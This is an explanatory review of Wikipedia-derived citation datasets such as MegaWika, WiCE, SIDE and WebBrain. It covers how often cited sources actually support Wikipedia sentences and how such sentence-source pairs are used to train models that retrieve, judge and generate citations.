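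Despite these differences, the raters rank sites similarly. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86. Raters can still disagree widely about individual sites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the news site Common Dreams gets 0.75 from Media Bias/Fact Check and 0.03 from a group of professional fact-checkers.

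The scores also aren't interchangeable, even when the rankings are similar. NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 would classify 80% of the domains rated by the fact-checkers as low quality, but only 29% of those rated by Ad Fontes. This is partly because the fact-checkers rated only 60 domains, most of them poor.

Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into one score for 11,520 domains. They estimated each rater's missing scores from the existing ones, then calculated the weighted combination that captures the most variation, about 68%. The score covers far more domains than most of the raters do, but many of the ratings behind it are estimates. The fact-checkers rated 60 domains, about half a percent of the total.

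Later papers use different cutoffs for this score. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) divides high from low quality at 0.5, so it classifies Fox News, at 0.53, as high quality. *Network Information Enhances Unreliable News Domain Detection* (2026) labels scores from 0.33 to 0.66 "questionable", a range that includes Fox News. Lin and colleagues left NewsGuard out of the published score because the company doesn't allow others to publish aggregates that include its ratings, but *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* mistakenly lists it as one of the score's inputs.

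NewsGuard's ratings are now the subject of a US lawsuit. Techdirt's *Newsmax Didn’t Like Its NewsGuard Rating, So The FTC Attacked NewsGuard* (2026), which openly takes NewsGuard's side, reports that NewsGuard sued the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) after the agency acted against it. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that a federal appeals panel in the same dispute questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about the harm done by an FTC investigation and by a merger settlement in the advertising industry. The combined score gives Newsmax, a conservative news channel, 0.29 without any input from NewsGuard, so other raters also have a low opinion of it. The raters could still share a bias, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that combining the ratings would not remove it.

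A rating for a whole site is also a coarse way to check one citation. Low-rated sites often reprint Associated Press stories, and a filter based on site ratings would drop those too.

### What filtering removes

Most Wikipedia citations have no reliability label, so a filter's effect depends mainly on how it treats unlabeled sources. *What did Elon change?* (2025), a comparison of Wikipedia with Elon Musk's Grokipedia, found that 12.7% of Wikipedia citations go to "generally reliable" sources on the perennial list, 2.9% to "generally unreliable" ones and 0.04% to blacklisted ones. A filter that kept only the generally reliable sources would discard 87% of citations, while one that dropped only the unreliable and blacklisted ones would discard about 3%. News-site ratings also leave most citations unlabeled. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) reports a match with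 Media Bias/Fact Check for only 10.4% of citations. The unlabeled majority presumably includes books, scientific journals, government pages and local papers, many of them good sources.

*Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) measured the gap in reliability ratings across languages for news outlets in search results, not for sources in Wikipedia. It found no combined score for most Brazilian outlets and had to leave Brazil out of that part of its analysis. Even for Britain and the United States, only 40.9% of outlets had a score, although those outlets supplied 71.6% of the results. Requiring a rating would therefore probably remove most Brazilian journalism from a Portuguese corpus and many small outlets from an English one.

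MegaWika 2's text grades look more even across languages. Precision for grades 4 and 5 combined differs by only 0.06 between the best and the worst language. But this precision again measures agreement with GPT-4o, and about four human-graded texts per language are too few to show whether GPT-4o judges Khmer pages as well as English ones.

A text-quality filter is designed to remove paywall notices, which belong in grade 1. It is less certain whether this removes more good journalism than bad. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) examined robots.txt files, which site owners use to ask particular programs to stay away. Among sites that had such a file, 60.0% of reputable news sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites had been 23% in September 2023.

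If these sites also block the program that downloads Wikipedia's sources, a corpus of clean texts will contain too little reputable news. This is an inference and may be wrong, because compliance with robots.txt is voluntary, the study covers AI crawlers but not paywalls, and the sites may not list MegaWika 2's scraper. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested which sites actually refused to serve pages, they found a smaller difference between reputable and misinformation sites. Both Anthropic crawlers they tried were blocked by 16.9% of reputable sites and 9.8% of misinformation sites.

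The evidence is thinnest for older pages. Old links have had more time to break, and some broken links lead to error notices or a site's home page, so a filter on text quality probably removes more old citations than new ones, though Barham and colleagues don't report grades by citation age. Reliability labels can also be wrong about older pages, because most datasets apply today's rating to everything a site has published. For example, a filter that dropped all of CNET would also drop its articles from before October 2020, which Wikipedia's editors still consider generally reliable.

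Users of MegaWika 2 can measure some of these effects. Barham and colleagues point out that researchers can use the recorded download errors to look for bias in what is missing. Counting citations by language and website before and after a filter would show which sources it removes.

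## How often do Wikipedia's cited sources support its sentences?

Researchers have had people, and more recently language models, compare Wikipedia's sentences with the pages they cite, because a text-quality label can't show whether a page supports a sentence. Their estimates of how often the sources fail to support the sentences range from about 2% to more than 50%. Most of this spread comes from differences in what each group counted as a failure and which sentences it chose.

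### Does the source contain the event?

When Barham and colleagues built the first MegaWika, they sampled 3,504 passages from its English part. They aimed for five passages for each of about 590 types of event, process or state, as recognized by an automatic parser, so rare types count as much as common ones. Three crowdworkers compared each passage, with one event highlighted, with the scraped text of the cited page and judged whether the source contained exactly the same event, even if in different words. In the instructions, a source saying that John Smith "was employed" by Microsoft matches a passage about his hiring, but a source that mentions only his sister's hiring by Google does not.

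Crowdworkers judged by majority vote that 48.2% of the sources contained the event. Because there were so many passages, the sampling error is only about two percentage points. The judgments are less certain, because agreement among the crowdworkers was only 0.41 out of 1.

The figure also only approximates the rate of support. The test is too easy because a source can contain the event without supporting what the sentence says about it. A newsletter that describes the crowd at the opening of the Lower Marling footbridge contains the opening, but it doesn't support "The footbridge opened in 1931" unless it gives the year. The test can also be too strict. Some of the missing events probably came from sentences that the citation was never meant to cover, since the highlighted event can be in any sentence of the passage and Fetahu and colleagues found that most citations cover no more than one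 sentence.

### A score of 1.67 out of 3

Barham and colleagues then reviewed 150 items from the same sample themselves. Each item included a question and answer that a program had generated from the Wikipedia passage. The reviewers judged, among other things, whether the passage and the source answered the question. The last column of the table converts each average to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

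| What they judged | Average | Agreement (κ) | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction of the passage | 4.47 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| Scrape of the source | 3.96 of 5 | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Fluency of the question | 4.43 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Reasonableness of the question | 3.84 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Does the passage answer it? | 2.38 of 3 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| Does the source answer it? | 1.67 of 3 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
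| Correctness of the answer | 2.30 of 3 | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Barham and colleagues divide a score of 1.67 by 3 to get 55.67% and say that this resembles the 48.2% from the crowdworkers. But the scale starts at 1 ("completely unanswerable"), so the same division would have given 33% even if none of the sources had answered any of the questions. The correct conversion is (1.67 − 1) / (3 − 1), or about one third, so the two results are less similar than the 55.67% figure suggests.

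One third is an average score, not a share of sources. A third of the sources could have answered the question fully and the rest not at all, or two thirds could have answered it halfway. At most about a third of the scores can have been 3s. A source about stickers that turn from white to blue when they detect ethylene got a 3 for a question about that color change. A source about the island of Craigleith got a 1 for a question about what Cramond Island is made of.

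The questions are partly to blame. Even the passages from which the program generated them score only 0.69, and no source could answer a question like "what did the supreme court reinstate the two teachers?" The agreement figures, all between 0.20 and 0.43, are another reason to treat the review as a rough check of the pipeline rather than a measurement of Wikipedia.

The same team also collected graded judgments, because support is often a matter of degree. Two crowdworkers per item rated how strongly a source supported the answer to a question. After a filter removed text that looked like tables or reference lists, the set had 1,500 items for validation (tuning a program) and 1,000 for testing. Workers could also mark a question as nonsense or a source as irrelevant, and if either worker did so, the item received a strength of 0. This happened to 380 items, of which 207 were marked as nonsense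 and 199 as irrelevant (some were both). A zero can therefore mean either an irrelevant source or a nonsensical question, and a developer testing a citation checker should separate the two.

### Splitting sentences into facts

In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared Wikipedia's own sentences with the web pages they cite, rather than generating questions. They started from the sentences used for SIDE, a system that suggests better sources for Wikipedia, and retrieved the cited pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. GPT-3.5 split each sentence into about three facts. Crowdworkers, five per sentence in the development and test sets, labeled each fact as supported, partially supported or not supported. They also marked the source sentences that supported each fact and the unsupported words in partially supported facts. Agreement on the labels was 0.62, higher than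 in the MegaWika checks.

Each sentence's label follows from the labels for its facts. A sentence is supported if every fact is supported, unsupported if no fact has any support, and partially supported otherwise. The shares below come from the development set of 349 sentences.

| | Supported | Partially supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentences | 33.0% | 54.7% | 12.3% |
| Separate facts | 55.8% | 18.2% | 25.9% |

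The cited sources only partly support more than half of the sentences, which a yes-or-no label would hide. But the shares are weak evidence about Wikipedia as a whole, because Kamoi and colleagues kept only 16.3% of the sentences they started with. They wanted hard cases, so they dropped sentences that GPT-3.5 left as a single fact or split into more than six, then those in which an entailment model judged every fact supported. Under the extreme assumption that all the discarded sentences were fully supported, the share of fully supported sentences would be 89% instead of 33%.

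WiCE gives more detail about what a checker has to do. The cited pages had about 120 sentences per example, and a fact with some support needed 1.9 of those sentences on average. Kamoi and colleagues also examined 127 facts from 50 sentences that had at least partial support. Of these facts, 44% were near copies or simple rewordings of the source, about 53% required an inference about the situation described, and 3% required background knowledge.

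### Audits from 2024 to 2026

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) audited 1,485 biographies from MegaWika 2. The language model GPT-4o-mini split the sentences into facts, picked up to three source sentences relevant to each fact, and scored the support from −1 for refutation to 1 for full support. Facts that scored 0 or below counted as unsupported. In the body of the articles, the cited sources did not support 26.5% of the facts. This figure covers only sentences with their own citation and a source that a program could download, after low-quality text was filtered out. Walden and colleagues suspect that support would be lower if they had included every sentence that ought to have a citation.

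They also checked each article's lead, the introductory section, which usually has few citations because it summarizes the body. The body didn't support 19.3% of the facts in the leads, often dates and places of birth or death that appeared nowhere else in the article. They couldn't trace 82% of the lead facts through the body to a source, because the body sentences that supported them had no citations.

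The audit depends on labels from GPT-4o-mini. Three authors labeled 160 facts from ten articles, with two people labeling each fact. Their agreement was 0.54 and rose to 0.65 with the model's labels included, so the model's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's. But they had used the same 160 facts to choose the model's instructions, so agreement may be lower on new articles.

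An evaluation by human experts produced a similar figure. The Signpost (2024), the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, reported on a test by the developers of WikiCrow, an AI system that writes Wikipedia-style articles. The experts graded 375 statements from paired WikiCrow and Wikipedia articles without knowing which were from Wikipedia. Of the Wikipedia statements, 24.9% had a citation that didn't support them and 13.6% had no citation, so about 29% of the statements with citations were not supported by them. The developers stood to benefit if Wikipedia did badly, but hiding the origin of the statements limits how much this could have biased the grades.

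A researcher checked citations that editors had added to English Wikipedia in December 2025 and described the results in *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a page on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of Wikipedia's parent organization. Of the first 51 claims, about 30% had full support, 25% partial support and 25% none. The other 20% cited pages that were not in English or that the researcher couldn't read. All 51 claims came from editors with fewer than ten edits, and the researcher expected the rate of unsupported claims across Wikipedia to be much lower.

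*AI Source Verification* (2026), by the volunteer editor Alaexis, gives the lowest estimate. Alaexis wrote a tool that uses a language model to check citations, and found genuine accuracy problems in roughly 2% to 5% of references. The tool misses about 30% of unsupported citations, so the true rate may be somewhat higher. The estimate is informal, and Alaexis doesn't explain how the references were chosen.

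The gap between 2–5% and 25% is probably due largely to how strictly support was judged. When the Wikimedia researcher tried a language model on some of the same claims, it rated one as less than fully supported, apparently because the source didn't confirm that Sabrina Carpenter is American. An audit that checks each fact separately counts that as a failure, though an editor looking for mistakes would ignore it. If both estimates are roughly right, about a quarter of cited facts, at least in biographies, aren't fully supported by the source text a program can retrieve, but only a few percent of citations have a problem an editor would want to fix.

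Cited sources support AI-written text much less often. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and others to edit Wikipedia, ran its participants' work through an AI detector. Only 7% of the flagged articles cited sources that didn't exist, but more than two thirds contained a plausible sentence whose source was real and looked relevant but lacked the information, according to its post *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026). In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence was unsupported by its source, according to a passage from the post quoted in Wikimedia Phabricator's *[Signal] Identify cases where reference does not support published claim*.

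The age of a corpus therefore affects how much AI text it is likely to contain. The detector found almost no AI text from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and the first MegaWika uses Wikipedia dumps from March to October of that year. MegaWika 2 uses dumps from May 2024, when AI use among the participants was already rising. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) reports that this use peaked in spring 2025 and that English Wikipedia banned text from chatbots in March 2026. A corpus built from dumps of early 2025 could contain more sentences that nobody compared with their sources.

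### Why a check fails

A failed check can have at least five causes, only one of which is a mistake by the editor. The table lists four of the checks and the causes each can identify.

| Cause | MegaWika event check | WiCE | Walden and colleagues | Wikimedia Phabricator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scraper retrieved the wrong text | No | No | Partly, by filtering first | Yes |
| The page has changed since the edit | No | No | No | No |
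| The source covers only part of the sentence | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The reader needs background knowledge | No | Only for supported claims | No | In single cases |
| The editor made a mistake | No | No | No | In single cases |

Bad scrapes are common enough to distort any audit that relies on downloaded text. In the MegaWika review, a passage comparing Joseph Smith's revelations with Tibetan tradition cites a book, but the scraped text is only the book's table of contents. Crowdworkers would have had to answer no even if the book discusses the comparison at length. The Wikimedia researcher could separate such cases by recording what happened to each link. Of 251 claims with a web address, 192 returned a page, 46 returned an error (usually because the site refused access) and 13 never loaded. Some of the 192 pages were paywalled or hid their text behind another click. Including citations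 with no web address, almost half of all new citations could not be evaluated automatically.

None of these researchers could tell which cited pages had changed since the edit, because they had no copy of what the editor saw. The Wikimedia researcher checked pages within weeks of the edits, so they had less time to change, but five links already led to "page not found" errors. For MegaWika and WiCE, years may have passed. Comparing each current page with an archived copy from about the date of the edit would show how often cited pages change.

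Checking each fact separately can show that a source supports only part of a sentence, but not whether that's a problem. The Wikimedia researcher gives the example of a sentence saying that Soundgarden was among the first grunge bands to sign to a major label when it signed to A&M Records in 1989. The sentence contains about four facts, and a source might confirm the signing but not the year or the "among the first" claim. The editor may have meant another reference, perhaps in the next sentence, to cover the rest. Kamoi and colleagues partly address this by giving annotators all the web pages cited for a sentence, but annotators still wouldn't see a book cited alongside those pages.

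Missing background knowledge is the cause of failure with the least evidence. The 3% in WiCE measures how often background knowledge helped among facts that annotators accepted as at least partially supported, so it doesn't show how often a lack of it made a fact fail. Sometimes the missing knowledge is about the source rather than the subject. The Wikimedia researcher found that verifying a claim sometimes requires the source's publication date or author, which a scraper may leave out of the main text.

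To identify real mistakes, a person has to compare the sentence with its source and rule out other explanations. One new sentence in the Wikimedia sample said that future missions may use paints made from radiation-resistant fungi on the walls of spacecraft. The source discussed such paints and space travel, but the researcher found nothing in it about future missions and marked the claim as unsupported. Kamoi and colleagues believe that many of the unsupported claims in WiCE are true, and the Wikimedia researcher thought the same of most of the partially supported claims in the Wikimedia sample.

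### Sources in other languages

All of these checks used English Wikipedia. In other editions, a checker often has to compare a sentence in one language with a source in another. Barham and colleagues identified the language of the scraped sources in the first MegaWika and found the following shares.

| Language of the source | Share of citations in the 49 other editions |
|---|---|
| English | 48% |
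| The edition's own language | 33% |
| Another language | 19% |

Arabic Wikipedia cites Arabic pages only 9% of the time, and Chinese Wikipedia cites Chinese pages 12% of the time. In the Xhosa, Pashto and Khmer editions, nearly 90% of the sources are in English. English Wikipedia is the exception, citing pages in other languages only 11% of the time. The program identified the language from the scraped text, so an error message in English counts as an English source even if the missing article was in Arabic. The English shares may therefore be somewhat too high.

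MegaWika 2 provides English translations of the articles' sentences but not of their sources. For the 48% of citations that go to English pages, a checker can compare the translated sentence with the source. For the 33% that go to pages in the edition's own language, it can compare the untranslated sentence with the source if it can process that language. The remaining 19% go to pages in a third language, such as a Polish newspaper cited in a Ukrainian article. Checking these requires either a translation of the source or a model that can compare texts across languages.

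A mistranslation can change whether a source appears to support a sentence. Suppose a Spanish article correctly says a footbridge closed in 1978 and cites council minutes that record the closure, but the translation says it opened that year. The minutes don't support the translated sentence, so the editor appears to have made a mistake. A mistranslation could also hide a real mistake by making an unsupported sentence match its source.

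Barham and colleagues had no correct translations to compare with MegaWika 2's, so they measured fluency instead, using perplexity. This is a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log p(*wᵢ* | *w₁*, …, *wᵢ₋₁*))

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Lower perplexity means more predictable, and usually more fluent, text. The translations in MegaWika 2 had lower perplexity than those made for the first MegaWika in most languages, though Arabic, Persian and Thai were much worse.

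The formula uses only the English translation, not the original sentence, so "The footbridge opened in 1978" can score as well as "The footbridge closed in 1978" whichever is the correct translation. The results also give reason for caution, because two of the three translation systems, including the one used for MegaWika 2, scored better on the smaller Wikipedias than on the larger ones, although systems usually translate less well from languages with little training text. One possible explanation is that a system can produce smooth, generic English even when it captures little of the original sentence's meaning.

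Barham and colleagues note that fluency and accuracy tend to rise together across whole collections of translations, which is how they used the measure. They add that this doesn't hold for individual sentences, which are what a citation checker works on. To find out how often the meaning survives, bilingual readers would have to compare a sample of the translations with the originals, especially the names, dates and negations. Among these audits, only the Wikimedia researcher's looked at foreign-language sources. The researcher used translation to read the 10% of sources that weren't in English, only about five pages, and found about the same mix of full, partial and missing support.

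## How are these corpora used to train models?

A model trained on Wikipedia sentences paired with their sources learns from the mismatches that an auditor would count as errors. The harm depends on the task, because a builder can turn one record into several kinds of training example by choosing which parts the model sees and which it must produce.

### One record, four tasks

The invented sentence "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931 and closed in 1978" cites a newsletter for the opening date and council minutes for the closing date. Its record includes the newsletter's full text, but only an editor's quotation from the minutes.

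**Finding the source.** The builder cuts the sentence at the first citation's offset, which leaves "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931". This text, with the article's title and the sentence before it, becomes the query *q*. The newsletter is the right answer *d⁺*, and the builder adds some wrong pages *d⁻*. The retriever gives each page a score *s*, and training lowers

−log [ exp s(q, d⁺) / (exp s(q, d⁺) + Σ exp s(q, d⁻)) ]

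which falls as the newsletter's score rises above the others. Qian and colleagues trained WebBrain's retriever with a loss of this type. They drew wrong passages from ranks 30 to 50 of a keyword search, presumably because these look relevant but are unlikely to be correct.

**Writing a cited sentence.** The input is the title, the preceding text and the numbered sources. The builder uses the offsets to put markers into the target: "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931 [1] and closed in 1978 [2]." Training then lowers

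−Σ log p(wᵢ | sources, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

where the *w* are the target's words and markers. Because the text of the minutes is missing, the builder should either supply the quotation as source 2 or cut the second half of the sentence. Otherwise the model must produce "1978" from a source that doesn't contain it.

A model that judges support takes a claim and a source as input and outputs a label, which the record doesn't have. A builder can assume that the newsletter supports its claim and pair the same claim with a random page as an unsupported example. But a model can tell these two examples apart just by checking whether the claim and source share a topic. Changing 1931 to 1932 in the claim makes a harder unsupported example. Human labels like those in WiCE avoid the need to assume that a cited source supports its claim, but they are expensive.

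Some models are trained to detect whether a sentence needs a citation. The input is a sentence with any citation or "citation needed" tag removed. The label is "yes" if the sentence had either one and "no" if it had neither. A sentence such as "The village spans the Marl" may therefore be labelled "no" only because editors overlooked it. For *Citation Needed* (2019), members of the English, French and Italian Wikipedia communities helped to label the data. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) describes a finer distinction, between statements that need a news citation and those that need another kind.

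### MegaWika's two baselines

Barham and colleagues used the first MegaWika to train a retriever that finds the cited page for a passage in any of 50 languages. They used up to 50,000 training examples per language and a pool of 72 million source texts. They compared their retriever with an existing one trained on question-answering data, keeping the same base model and training process so that only the data differed.

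| Cited source ranked in the top | Trained on questions | Trained on citations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| 100 | 11.7% | 33.6% |
| 1,000 | 18.5% | 48.6% |

These figures must be the share of passages whose source appeared by a given rank, although the paper calls them precision. Each passage has only one correct source, so precision at 1,000 could never exceed 0.1%. The figures show that training on citations roughly triples a retriever's success at finding citations. The trained retriever still failed to put the cited page in its top 1,000 for more than half of the passages. Some of those failures were probably unavoidable, because some of the stored "sources" are paywall notices unrelated to the passage.

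The second baseline used MegaWika's machine-generated questions to train a model to answer questions in 11 languages. Barham and colleagues first kept only the questions whose answer appeared word for word in the Wikipedia passage. They trained two models on these, then dropped every question that neither these models nor a third, trained on the English dataset SQuAD, answered correctly. They repeated this filtering and retraining, and the share of exactly correct answers on the test set XQuAD rose from 73.1% after one round to 76.6% and then 78.1%. The same kind of model scored 77.0% when trained on XQuAD's own translated training data.

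Filtering improved the noisy data enough to match a purpose-built dataset. Part of the gain may have come from style, because XQuAD is a translation of SQuAD questions and a SQuAD-trained model helped choose which questions to keep. The experiment also tests how well models read Wikipedia passages, not the pages those passages cite.

### SIDE: flagging weak citations and suggesting better ones

Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI*, trained a system called SIDE on about 3.8 million English Wikipedia citations. Given a claim, SIDE searches 134 million web pages for candidate sources in two ways. One program, trained on the titles of pages that editors cited, generates a keyword query. Another converts the claim and each passage into vectors and looks for the closest match. A third program, the verification engine, then scores each candidate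 passage paired with the claim, and each page gets the score of its best passage. If a candidate scores higher than the existing citation, SIDE suggests it as a replacement.

The verification engine learned to score the editor's citation above the pages returned by the search. This signal is noisy because one of those pages may be the better source. Petroni and colleagues accepted the noise because they reasoned that editors' choices are right often enough to be informative on average.

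On held-out citations, SIDE ranked the source the editor had cited first 48.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for keyword search alone and 17.1% for vector search alone. In about 15% of cases, the cited page wasn't among the 200 search results, so SIDE could not rank it.

Petroni and colleagues also tested whether low scores identify bad citations. They mixed 730 citations that editors had tagged as failing verification with 738 from featured articles, which editors have selected for their quality. At a cut-off that caught 15% of the failures, about 90% of the flagged citations were real failures. This is a good result for an engine that was never trained on tagged failures, but it depends on half of the test citations being bad. If only one in twenty were bad, about a third of the flags would be right at the same error rates. The tagged failures may also be unusually easy to spot. Many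 link to a general address such as a newspaper's home page, and counting the parts of the web address worked surprisingly well.

Human raters then compared SIDE's suggestions with the existing citations for 2,016 claims, without knowing which was which. They preferred SIDE's suggestions more than 60% of the time, and 70% of the time for the tenth of citations that SIDE ranked most likely to fail. SIDE had scored its own suggestion higher for all 2,016 claims, so the preference doesn't extend to Wikipedia citations in general. The five raters for each claim saw only one passage from each source, and agreement among them was low (0.2).

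Petroni and colleagues rechecked 136 Wikipedia citations for which raters had found no supporting evidence. They also found no evidence in 41.3% of cases, but in 30.2% the source's text fully supported the claim, sometimes across several passages. The rest had partial evidence, or evidence behind a paywall or in material such as video.

Wikipedia users were less satisfied with the citations. In a trial with full source texts, 43 users made 106 judgments on claims whose citations SIDE had scored poorly. They chose the existing citation 16% of the time and SIDE's 26% of the time, and often chose neither. SIDE was therefore better at finding citations that needed attention than at replacing them.

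### WebBrain's article generator

SIDE and the MegaWika baselines do not write reports. For MegaWika 2, Barham and colleagues trained the model that grades scraped text, but did not train a model to write reports. Walden and colleagues later used the corpus to audit biographies, also without training a model to write. The evidence on report writing comes from other collections.

Qian and colleagues trained a generator called ReGen on WebBrain to write the first section of a Wikipedia article from up to five source passages. Its encoder processes each passage separately, together with the article's title, and its decoder draws on all the results at once as it writes. In the first stage of training, a warm-up, the model was given one source and learned to produce the sentence that cited it. In the second, it learned to write whole sections from several sources, with citation markers. Training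 sentences that matched no source ended in "[0]", so the model could learn to leave a sentence uncited.

Three annotators compared ReGen's texts with those of other models and judged, among other things, how much of each text its sources supported.

| Comparison | ReGen better supported | Tie | Other better supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design without the warm-up | 37% | 51% | 12% |
| BART, without sources | 42% | 46% | 12% |
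| GPT-3, without sources | 72% | 4% | 24% |

The first row is the best evidence for training on sentence-source pairs, because the two models it compares differ only in the warm-up. The win over GPT-3 is less informative because GPT-3, though much larger, generated its text without access to sources.

ReGen was less successful at learning where to put its citations. The decoder blends all the passages, which makes it hard to tell which one a sentence came from. In their demonstration system, Qian and colleagues therefore used the model to determine when to cite, but chose which passage to cite by its word overlap with the finished sentence.

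### When the target goes beyond the source

One of WebBrain's examples shows the main danger of such training. The source passage for an article on Charles Lovell, a British trade unionist, comes from his obituary in the *Guardian*. It mentions that he died aged 91 and began work in 1939, but gives no date of birth or death. The target Wikipedia text begins with both dates, 1923 and 13 October 2014. The version of the generator without the warm-up gave them as 1921 and 30 June 2011. These dates are wrong and also contradict the source, since someone born in 1921 could not have been 91 in June 2011.

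Training rewards this behavior, although one example can't prove where a mistake came from. Whenever a target contains a date, training raises the probability of that date, whether or not the source contains it. The model can reduce its loss by recalling the date from earlier training, or by learning that biographies open with two plausible dates. Omitting the dates doesn't reduce the loss, because the target includes them. If a citation marker follows a date that is missing from the source, the model also learns to cite sources for information they don't contain.

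Such pairs are common. Crowdworkers found the highlighted event in only 48.2% of the MegaWika sources they checked. Sometimes the mismatch comes from how the corpus was built. The full obituary may well give Lovell's dates, but WebBrain cuts every source to one passage of at most 256 tokens.

Sources that support only part of a claim affect retrieval, judging and writing models differently. A retriever can still learn from a claim paired with a newsletter that confirms only one of its two dates, because the newsletter is the right page to find. If the corpus builder labels the same pair "supported", a model trained to judge support learns to be too lenient. A model trained to write reports learns to add unsupported details when its target texts contain them.

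### Filtering and rewriting the targets

The simplest remedy is to drop bad pairs. Filtering by MegaWika 2's text-quality labels can remove error pages, but not a clean obituary that lacks a date. WebBrain's word-overlap filter compares the sentence with its source, but a sentence can share most of its words with a source and still add a date, as the Lovell example shows. Qian and colleagues report no generator trained on unfiltered pairs, so the filter's effect is unknown. The gains from filtering in MegaWika's question-answering experiment are encouraging, but a wrong answer to a short question is much easier to detect than one unsupported detail in a paragraph.

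A more drastic remedy is to keep the sources and replace the human text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *WIKIGENBENCH*, decided against training on Wikipedia's own articles because too many of their citation links fail. Instead, they had GPT-4 write 1,011 new articles with citations from the source documents, then trained four smaller models on these articles. The table shows citation recall and precision before and after training. Recall here is the share of sentences that an entailment model classifies as supported by at least one cited passage.

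| Model | Recall before | Recall after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.9% | 24.7% | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 8.9% | 27.6% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Vicuna 7B | 4.4% | 25.8% | 4.4% | 22.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 11.0% | 29.6% | 10.7% | 26.7% |

All four models improved, but they stayed below GPT-3.5, which reached 38.8% recall and 36.7% precision without this training. Much of the gain may have come from learning to add citations at all, since both scores average over every sentence, including uncited ones, and a single pass through the training data already brought a marked improvement. No model was trained on the human articles for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-4's articles were better targets. The models are now old, so the figures are useful for judging the effect of the training, but not what current systems can do.

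Rewriting has drawbacks. GPT-4 can also add information that its sources lack, and a model trained on its articles will learn to do the same. The trained models lost most of their ability to write section headings in the required format.

A less drastic option would be to edit the human-written sentence. If a checker finds that the newsletter supports only the opening date, the builder can shorten the target to "The footbridge at Lower Marling opened in 1931 [1]." This keeps the editor's wording and avoids rewarding the model for inventing a closing date. But a lenient checker leaves unsupported details in, and a strict one deletes facts that a reader could reasonably infer, which teaches the model to leave out too much.

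Better training data may also matter less than better search. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 random passages from the collected documents, its citation score was 30%. Choosing the passages with a simple keyword method raised the score to 49% without any training. Recall was almost the same with pages that Wikipedia editors had cited (35.7%) as with pages from a search engine (36.0%).

### Learning to cite without Wikipedia's citations

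Other researchers avoid the problem by using a different training signal. *Teaching Language Models to Support Answers with Verified Quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, GopherCite, which answers a question and backs the answer with a quotation from a web page. People compared pairs of these answers, a second model learned to predict their preferences, and GopherCite learned to write answers that the second model scored highly. Raters judged its answers to be high quality for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of more open-ended ones. When GopherCite declined to answer the third of questions for which its confidence was lowest, the figures rose to 90% and 80%.

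Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so *LongCite* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) uses citations written by a model. An existing language model reads a long document and writes a question and an answer about it. The pipeline then finds the parts of the document that support each statement in the answer, narrows them down to individual sentences, and drops answers with too few citations. Training on about 45,000 of these examples enabled two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to surpass GPT-4o in citation quality on the paper's own benchmark. Unlike a Wikipedia article, each answer is written from a document that the builder already has in full, so it should contain fewer facts from elsewhere.

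SelfCite needs neither human ratings nor a stronger model's citations for its reward. In *SelfCite* (2025), Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues test a citation by removing the cited text. Let *C* be the whole document, *E* the cited sentences and *r* the statement that cites them. The reward adds two quantities:

[log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)] + [log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)]

Chuang and colleagues score a citation with the reward log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E), where r is the statement, E is the cited text and C is the whole document. This reward is the sum of two differences. The first, log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E), is large if the statement becomes much less likely once the cited text is removed, which suggests that the citation is necessary. The second, log p(r | E) − log p(r | C), is high if the cited text alone makes the statement about as likely as the whole document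 does, which suggests that the citation is sufficient. They used the reward both to choose among several candidate citations and to train the model to prefer the better ones. This raised a combined measure of citation precision and recall by up to 5.3 points on the benchmark from *LongCite*.

This reward comes closer than the others to measuring which text the model relied on. It can fail if the document repeats a fact. If two sentences give the bridge's opening date, removing one barely changes the probability of "1931", so a good citation may receive a low reward.

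All three methods teach a model to produce citations along with its answer. A system can also write first and look for sources afterwards. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025), Saxena, Bommireddy and colleagues compared the two approaches on four datasets. Adding citations afterwards covered more of the statements with competitive accuracy, while citing during writing was more precise. They found that search quality mattered most in both approaches, and they recommend adding citations afterwards for most high-stakes uses.

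### The models have already read Wikipedia

According to Barham and colleagues, Wikipedia is part of every known recipe for pretraining large language models, and some developers use it again in a final stage of pretraining. A model may therefore have seen a Wikipedia sentence many times before a researcher asks it to write that sentence from a source.

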